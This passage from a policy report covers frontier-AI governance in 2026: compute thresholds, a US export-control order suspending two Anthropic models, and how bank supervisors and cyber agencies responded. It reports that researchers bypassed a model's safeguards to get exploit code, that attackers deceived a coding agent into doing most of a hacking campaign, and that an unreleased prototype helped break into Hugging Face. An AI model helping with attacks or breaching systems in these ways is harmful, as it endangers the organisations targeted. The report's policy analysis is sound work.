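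The Chinese rules also exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public. The government's AI safety framework of September 2025 discusses cyberattacks and loss of control, but it consists of recommendations.

| Jurisdiction | Can it require testing? | Can it stop a release? | Does it cover internal use? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, and the Commission can run its own tests | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or emergency order | Disputed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
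| California | Developers must assess risks, by methods they choose | No | Yes, through regular summaries to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Much as in California | No | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal government | No general power | No general power, though export controls and FTC orders can restrict a model | Only where another law happens to apply | Depends on the law used |
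| UK | No | No | No | None specific to frontier models |
| China | Yes, for services to the public, mainly on content | Yes, for services to the public | No | Suspension of the service, and fines of up to 10 million yuan |

Existing laws are weakest on developers' internal use of their models. The EU has by far the strongest powers but may not be able to use them before a model reaches the market. California is told about internal risks but has no power to act on them.

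### What compute thresholds measure

The EU and California both decide which models to cover mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each token of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher. Both laws also count operations from later stages of training, such as fine-tuning.

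Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation, which is a problem for laws that rely on a fixed compute threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic has trained any model above that threshold, California's SB 53 still requires it to have a framework. But the duty to publish a risk summary at release applies to each frontier model separately, and a model below the threshold does not legally count as a frontier model, however capable it is.

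The gap is likely to widen. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. To estimate the cost, assume a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| When | Operations for the same capability | Cost of renting the chips | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
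|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | About $139 million | Yes | At the line |
| After one year | 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 | About $23 million | Yes | No |
| After two years | 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 | About $4 million | No | No |

The computing needed for the capability drops below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's after about 15 months. This result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency only tripled each year, the same capability would still take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, just enough for the EU to cover it. The sixfold rate is also not a measurement of hacking skill, and the computing needed for that may fall at a different rate. The prices leave out researchers' salaries, data and failed experiments, and a newcomer would have to learn methods that the leading companies keep secret. Even so, laws that cover only today's most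 expensive models could miss models with the same abilities within a couple of years.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this for long. It would also subject many harmless models trained with older, less efficient methods, and the small companies that made them, to the rules.

### The case for keeping them, and the alternatives

Compute still has an advantage over any test of ability because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A regulator can therefore ask about security and testing plans before the model exists. The figure is also fairly easy to check against the number of chips and how long they ran, and a model cannot lower it by deliberately performing badly on a test. Kaplan, despite his figures, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

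A compute threshold matters less if it only decides which developers a regulator looks at first. The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability. Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, so a dangerous model below 10^25 operations can still be regulated. SB 53 has no similar provisions, so California's legislature would have to change the threshold itself. A licensing system based on compute alone, which Just Security has proposed as one option, would have the same problem in a more serious form, because a developer below the threshold would need no licence at all.

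The most direct alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. A law could apply extra duties to any model that completes a range like AISI's Zero Energy. That rule would have covered both Astra models, however much compute they used. But the test comes after training, its result depends on the tester's tools and budget, and a range can soon go out of date, as AISI's hardest one did. Someone would also have to decide which of the thousands of models below the compute threshold to test.

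OpenAI's leaders have suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He argues that using it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which makes models more capable in ways perplexity does not capture.

Another option is to regulate the company instead of the model. SB 53 does this in part with its $500 million revenue test. A law could drop the compute threshold and cover everything a large AI developer builds, including prototypes it never intends to sell. This would work for the few companies at the frontier now, and it would have covered OpenAI's July accident. But it would miss a small company that reached the same capability two years later for a few million dollars.

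Because these methods have different weaknesses, a legislature would do better to combine them than to choose one. A law could impose basic duties on large developers for all their work, require early notice of the biggest training runs through a compute threshold, and use test results to decide when a model needs restrictions. The EU already has most of these parts, but it lacks a clear duty covering prototypes. The AI Office would also have to find a small, dangerous model before it could designate it, and its few dozen evaluators are already busy with large models.

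## What happened when the United States applied export controls to AI models?

American officials had no general power to stop the release of a frontier model, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop two of them. Export control law lets a government forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off its two newest models for every customer, including Americans.

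### From launch to restoration

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable went to the general public with filters that blocked most cyber work, while Mythos, which had fewer restrictions, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government and AISI both tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

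At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes this wording and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off access for everyone.

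On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day.

The terms are only partly public. DW reported, from a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had also written on 26 June that the company would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. The fullest list is in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), where the company promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious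 jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement also affects customers.

### What set it off

Reuters saw the letter and reported that it cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg, which had a copy, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if he named the legal ground but gave no supporting facts.

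Anthropic has confirmed the most widely reported trigger. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers of computing power, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer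 Moonshot AI.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Chinese intelligence gained nothing from this bypass that it could not already get in China. But the company ran those tests while preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and they showed only what the bypass had produced so far. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, and officials could reasonably fear that whoever had got past them once would do so again with worse results.

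According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers praised both the original safeguards and the new ones. That makes the emergency look smaller in retrospect, though the public learned of this assessment from the company it favours. Riegler and colleagues point out that there was no shared standard for scoring how dangerous a jailbreak was.

Other explanations have less support. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. The other is that the order continued an existing feud. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the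 June order, which did not dispel the suspicion that it was part of the feud.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the official defence at a House hearing in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks itself, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. His account is hard to reconcile with CAISI's reported praise for the original safeguards, unless its researchers changed their minds after closer testing.

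### What counts as an export

Kessler's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act. Usually an exporter checks whether its product is on a control list, where the product is going and who will use it, then applies for a licence if the rules require one. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on specific exports. It had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

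Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), exports include shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code (the program as its authors wrote it) to a foreigner inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreigner inspects something that reveals the technology or code, or receives either one in a spoken or written exchange.

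These definitions work well for a blueprint handed to a visiting engineer. But when somebody in Toronto asks Fable a question, the question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, while the model's weights stay on the servers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government might claim to control.

| Possible export | Foreigners affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
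| The model's weights | Employees who can handle the weights, and anyone sent a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |
| The model's answers | Users who receive information needed for controlled items, such as hacking tools | Most answers contain nothing of the kind |

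Lutnick's order covered all foreign access, which was its weakest claim legally. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though legislators do sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

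The government would probably reply that access to a model amounts to a release if enough questions can extract the model's abilities. In this process, called distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from the finished program that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

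In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule written for AI models. It put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list, using a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Even that rule would not have covered customers who only asked a model questions.

### Why allies and foreign staff lost access

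Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, a regulation about military intelligence. It concerns Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two further groups of countries, which include Iran and North Korea, but the order applied equally to Canada and Norway.

A worldwide ban has some logic, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Singapore. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services. But the firm knew of no precedent for requiring a licence on those grounds for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The Commerce Department also acted alone, although the United States normally coordinates controls on dual-use technology with its allies.

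Foreign staff lost access because the law treats a foreigner in California much like a foreigner abroad, unless the person has permanent residence. For employees who handle the weights, this part of the order has the best legal support. It is also among the least sensible parts in practice, because it shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

### Notice and appeal

The 2018 law sets out a process for deciding which emerging technologies to control, including consultation between departments and a public comment period. It also allows interim controls, which can be imposed "by informing a person that a license is required for export" (FindLaw). It is disputed whether Commerce can use this interim power without going through the process first. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).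 Kessler told the July hearing that no other department had conducted a review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

A company has few ways to contest export controls. Congress exempted them from the sections of administrative law that normally require public notice of rules and let courts review agencies' decisions, as the statute on govinfo shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* allows people directly harmed by many of its actions to appeal within 45 days, but the appeal goes to the under secretary, Kessler. Anthropic would have been asking the head of the bureau that had restricted its models to reconsider. It negotiated instead, and the dispute ended within the 45 days.

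Courts can still consider whether an agency had the legal authority to act. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order for lack of that authority, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide.

### Reactions

More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions on a tool they use in their work. A security researcher quoted by R Street, a free-market think tank, called the order "an own goal" and said the Amazon team had asked questions any defender would ask.

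Some of the sharpest criticism of the export control order came from people who want governments to be able to block models. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument". Ten days before the export control order, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Dario Amodei had called for compulsory testing by outside experts two days before the export control order. Even while complying, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

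Other countries worried about who would be cut off next. Macron, who had called the measure nationalist, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared American control of the models to Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. He expected some countries to choose weaker models they could rely on.

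Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it is a mistake to read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support him, since Americans lost access too and the dispute was about one company's safeguards. But a European hospital or bank that depends on a model still needs to know whether it will work tomorrow, and the motive for turning it off matters little to them.

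### Dependence as a security problem

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, make the fullest case that such dependence is dangerous in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). They begin with a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers deceived Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Most of the break-ins failed, and the model invented some of its findings, but the campaign showed that a state could use a commercial model to attack on a scale that once required many skilled people.

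Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws, provided they have access. Earlier research on cyber defense described "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets and face attackers with AI but can't use it themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski extend the term to countries whose enemies have frontier models and whose own defenders do not, whether because the country can't afford them or because another government has withdrawn its permission. They argue that the events of June showed that a government can withdraw permission in this way.

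The obvious remedy is for each country to build its own frontier model, but very few can. The cost of training at the frontier has been growing two to three and a half times a year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a mixture of cheaper measures:

- negotiating guarantees of access with the countries that produce the models
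- running models on domestic hardware, even if somebody else trained them
- keeping open-weight models in reserve
- pooling computing power and expertise with neighbours
- training and retaining specialists
- continuing to invest in basic security

They compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone was enough to make Europe build Galileo at great expense, despite decades of alliance. The comparison is good, but it weakens the case for the first item on their list. If allies did not trust American assurances about GPS, they have little reason to trust assurances about models. A guarantee in a commercial contract would be weaker still, since the provider has to obey its own government. The measures that would have helped in June are those that leave a country in control of a working model.

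An open-weight model does that, because nobody can switch off a copy that a defender has already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. When tested on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, while the best closed models averaged 20. It completed the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. These tests measured attack, so they are only indirect evidence of how well Kimi K3 would help somebody repair software. The next version may not be free to download, since China could restrict its exports too.

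The June episode did less damage to national defenses than Woodward and Rogoyski's argument might suggest. Fable had been on sale for three days and refused most security work, Mythos 5 had few users, and Anthropic's older models kept running. Woodward and Rogoyski call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems. Their argument will be stronger if defenders come to rely on frontier models to find and fix flaws. A country would then benefit from having a second model ready and having practiced switching to it.

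### Improvised power and its limits

The Commerce Department took two frontier models off the market worldwide in one evening with a single letter. The European Commission had much clearer legal powers but could not enforce them until August.

Speed is the main argument for acting this way. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and an attacker with a working bypass could have struck before it did. Officials also had to decide on incomplete evidence. They could restore a model they had suspended needlessly, as they did within three weeks, but they could not have undone a successful attack on a power grid. Criteria published in advance might have missed a new kind of bypass.

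The threat of another letter also strengthens the voluntary system. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". There is some evidence that the threat works. On 26 June, before the controls on Fable had ended, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who those partners were.

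That influence also worries critics. A developer can't prepare for a standard that nobody has written down, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Anthropic argued that applying the June standard consistently would stop almost every new release, because every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness. If the standard is applied selectively, an administration can use it to punish a company it dislikes. Neither approach encourages researchers to report flaws, since the weakness Amazon's team found in a partner's product led to a worldwide shutdown.

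The power is also narrower than it looked in June. Lutnick's order restricted access by foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. An export order also would not normally stop American employees from running a dangerous model inside the company, so it would have done little to prevent OpenAI's accident in July. It cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

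Commerce could fix some of these problems without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features concern them, BIS could publish a temporary control that applies to all developers. That would keep most of the speed and give companies a threshold to plan around. Kessler seemed unenthusiastic about going far in that direction. He expected more rules on frontier releases, but told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

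## What can bank supervisors and cyber agencies do without authority over the models?

Bank supervisors cannot stop Anthropic or OpenAI from releasing a model, but they have a good deal of power over the banks that attackers might use it against. They can inspect a bank's computer systems, order repairs and make a careless bank hold more capital. Cyber agencies such as Britain's NCSC rely mostly on advice. In 2026 both supervisors and cyber agencies responded to the new models by pressing potential targets to get better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them.

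### Rules for the victims

The EU's main law of this kind is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks and other financial firms to manage their technology risks, test their defenses, keep a register of their technology suppliers and report major incidents, normally within a day. These duties apply whatever tool an attacker uses, so supervisors did not need a new law when Mythos Preview appeared.

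| Measure | What it limits | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Attacks through known flaws | Stop an attack through a zero-day vulnerability |
| Dividing a network into sealed parts | How far an intruder can get | Keep the intruder out |
| Backups and practised recovery | The length of an outage | Make stolen data secret again |
| Incident reporting | Repeat attacks on other firms | Help the first victim much |
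| Stress tests | Neglect by a bank's managers | Prevent an attack |

Banks need some pushing to do all this, because each pays the full cost of its own security while part of the benefit goes to other banks, which are safer when an attack doesn't spread to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a paper for the IMF, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) give this weak incentive as one reason for governments to get involved. They worry more about scale than about new types of attack, because so many institutions use the same software and suppliers.

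The IMF had already set out its policy proposals on 7 May, in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026). It fears that one flaw in common software could hit many banks at once. If their customers could not make payments, worried lenders might withdraw funding, forcing the banks to sell assets quickly at low prices, which would hurt even banks that nobody had attacked. The IMF wants strict resilience standards, cyber stress tests, oversight by company boards, and closer cooperation between governments and firms on threats. It expects some attacks to succeed, so it particularly emphasizes fast recovery and stopping intruders from spreading. It doubts that restricting access to models can replace these measures: "Temporary containment is unlikely to substitute for durable defenses."

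### What supervisors did in 2026

The American authorities moved first, when Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called in bank chief executives in the week that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The ECB's supervisors instead planned to raise the model's risks in their regular talks with bank staff, according to Reuters' *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). Canadian officials also met bank executives. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said central banks had to understand the model's implications quickly.

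Europe then went further than the United States. By the end of May, the ECB was urging banks to fix flaws faster, while American regulators had set no formal expectations (Pape, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, 2026). That month, the Bank of England joined the British Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority in a statement on frontier AI, and by early July it had published a report on the risks (PYMNTS, *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*, 2026).

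The most concrete demand came on 7 July from Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter to the heads of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, she gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan with deadlines, staff and funding. The banks were to start with systems reachable from the internet, prepare for more frequent patches, and check that their suppliers could keep up. Over the longer term, they were to replace outdated systems and practise recovering from fast attacks that exploit unknown flaws. To free staff for this work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk by five months.

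According to Pape's *ECB tells banks: Fix AI cyber gaps by Oct. 31* (2026), the ECB's order also applied to the European units of four of the largest US banks: JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. By October, US and European regulators were asking banks about their recovery plans, their AI agents and their use of Chinese-built models, according to a Reuters report cited in Constantin's *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (2026).

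On 7 December, Buch said that the ECB was reviewing banks' plans and would share its findings with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. By then, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was selling a much stronger model. Buch had told banks to act on known weaknesses without delay, so some repairs presumably began sooner. But supervision works on an annual cycle, while frontier models now change every few months.

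Supervisors also need to learn from each other. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey chairs, coordinates financial authorities from the major economies. In May, Payment Expert (2026) expected the FSB to receive findings from the companies and banks testing Mythos. Those findings could help supervisors whose own banks had no access, if they were detailed enough to act on. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) lists deeper international cooperation on cyber defense as one of three priorities for central banks.

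### The test of 109 banks

The ECB ran a cyber test of 109 banks from January to July 2024, and its description of the scenario does not mention AI. Officials and journalists often cite the test as evidence of how prepared the euro area is. Some accounts describe it as a simulated AI-powered attack, and Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) wrongly dates its launch to April 2026.

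In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The banks had to show how they would manage the crisis, keep serving customers and restore their data. All answered a questionnaire and supplied documents, but only 28 had to carry out an actual recovery test and host a visit from supervisors. The ECB (2024) concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. The scenario is still relevant because a bank has to restore its databases whether a person or a model damaged them. The exercise provides little evidence about whether banks could cope with many new flaws at once or with an attacker who works through the night on hundreds of targets.

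The ECB's test offers unusually good evidence that supervisors can change what banks do. The results had no direct effect on banks' capital requirements, and the ECB did not publish individual banks' results. Even so, *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), a study of confidential data on the 109 banks, found that cybersecurity spending rose by about 45% across the sector after the ECB announced the test. Banks that had been spending less than their risks and finances would predict increased their spending by about 80% relative to other banks.

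Preparations for DORA, among other things, could explain the 45%. The result for laggards is stronger evidence because it compares banks that faced the same events. Laggards that received little attention from supervisors barely changed, which suggests that unusually low spenders would not simply have caught up anyway. Cyprus Mail also reports that the research found a 41.2% fall in the number of critical systems that are no longer supported.

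However, the banks' cyber security was already weak. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's annual review in November 2026 found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. The scores are stronger evidence of weakness than the number of banks with deficiencies, since a deficiency may be minor.

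### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning to business leaders. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This timeline referred to what models would be able to do, not to when a disaster would happen.

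The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) lists five practical actions:

1. Disconnect systems that do not need to be online, and limit access to the rest.
2. Install patches faster, especially on operational systems that go a long time between updates.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Tighten control over who can log in to critical systems, and review permissions regularly.
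5. Rehearse the response to a break-in, with the emphasis on fast containment and recovery.

The agencies also urged companies to use AI in their own defense. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement light on details and mostly a restatement of core security advice. The agencies admitted that the actions were not new, but familiar advice can still be right, and many organisations have not followed it. The forecast has also held up well, since by December two OpenAI models had broken through the British AISI's hardest test network, though no matching rise in real attacks had appeared by early November.

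A joint statement is not binding. The American agency CISA can order federal civilian agencies to install a patch, but it can only urge a private company to do so. Bank supervisors can follow up on their advice with inspections and penalties, which is probably why the ECB's letter was much more specific.

### The dispute over access

Banks want to use the best available model to find flaws in their systems before attackers do, but in April few could. Four large American banks besides JPMorgan Chase reportedly had access to Mythos, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution that did. This gap prompted Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel's complaint about "competitive distortions", which Bloomberg reported. Whether or not the financial system is harmed, a bank that can check its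 systems early has an advantage over one that can't.

On the day Nagel spoke, one source told Reuters that European banks might get access to Mythos within days, although another thought it could take weeks (Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 2026). But the US government intervened, according to Payment Expert, because it feared that such capabilities would spread too widely abroad or fall into the wrong hands. In early June, Anthropic was preparing to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would be the first EU body to have it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

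The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), it wrote that the companies later widened their programs to include EU institutions, though not in every member state, and that Anthropic then withdrew its latest models because of the American export-control order. Two weeks after the order ended, British banks still could not use Mythos, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

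The case for wider access is that it would give more defenders time to prepare before attackers obtain comparable models. The ESRB expects attackers to get them eventually, through leaks, theft, open release or their own development. It also warns that giving access only to certain institutions or countries would fragment the EU's single market in finance.

The argument against widening access to Mythos is that the risk of misuse grows with the number of users. A bank that uses Mythos over the internet never holds the weights, so it can't leak the model. But a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password could use the bank's account to look for flaws in someone else's systems until Anthropic noticed.

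How much a bank gains from access to a model depends on whose software has the flaw. A bank can't fix Windows itself, so for common products it matters more that the maker has access. But nobody else is likely to check the programs a bank wrote for itself or how it set up its network. The IMF noted in May that attackers find such closed, specialised software harder to target than open-source code, but it expected this protection to erode quickly. Banks therefore have the strongest case for access when it is limited to testing their own systems. Developers could grant that with less risk than general use by checking which systems the bank owns and monitoring its requests.

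Access has since become easier because security professionals can now apply to Anthropic and OpenAI for models with fewer restrictions. A European bank no longer needs an invitation, but it still needs the developer's approval, and the US government has shown that it can cut off foreigners' access. In mid-November, the ECB was still warning that unequal access put even well-defended banks at risk, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

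Banks have also begun to complain about the cost. Jamie Dimon, whose bank, JPMorgan Chase, was among the first to get protection against AI from AI companies, compared paying for it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists" (PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections*, 2026).

### OpenAI's plan for defenders

On 29 April, about three weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI published its own approach to access. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced a five-part action plan for "democratizing" cyber defense. The plan covers access for defenders, coordination between government and industry, the security of frontier models, oversight of their use, and consumer protection. Its main mechanism is tiered access, which gives users who pass OpenAI's vetting models that refuse less security work. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber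 AI access for vetted defenders* contrasts this with restricting models to a small group of approved organisations.

OpenAI argues that holding back the best model still leaves criminals with useful tools. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said that "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage" to attackers, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). This is a fair point about ordinary crime, but it is less persuasive about attacks that only the newest models can carry out, such as those on AISI's hardest range.

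In June, OpenAI began letting vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers. Until then, approved organisations had mostly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This is a sensible way to ease the trade-off, because one vetted company can protect hundreds of clients that don't have accounts themselves. But those clients then depend on that company and on OpenAI, and the ESRB lists reliance on a few AI providers among the new risks.

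OpenAI later published an open letter with more than 150 other organisations. It now also offers defenders $1 billion in credits for Daybreak, its range of security products. According to the security company SOCRadar, the letter asks governments to help hospitals, water utilities and local authorities get defensive AI, authorised testing and hands-on support. OpenAI also suggests judging the effort by how many organisations it protects, how quickly they contain incidents and whether the fixes work. These measures are demanding, given that Anthropic had marked few of the findings from its own program as fixed by November.

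The plan serves OpenAI's commercial interests. A hospital that builds its defenses with free credits may become a paying customer, and broad access lets OpenAI sell its strongest models sooner. OpenAI also decides who counts as a trusted defender. None of this makes the advice wrong, and officials with no commercial stake have also recommended AI tools for defense. Buch, though, told banks to assess the benefits and risks thoroughly first and to keep people in charge.

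### How far resilience can replace control

Resilience doesn't require anyone's consent in Washington or Beijing, and it helps against any model, including one that its developer never released, such as the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

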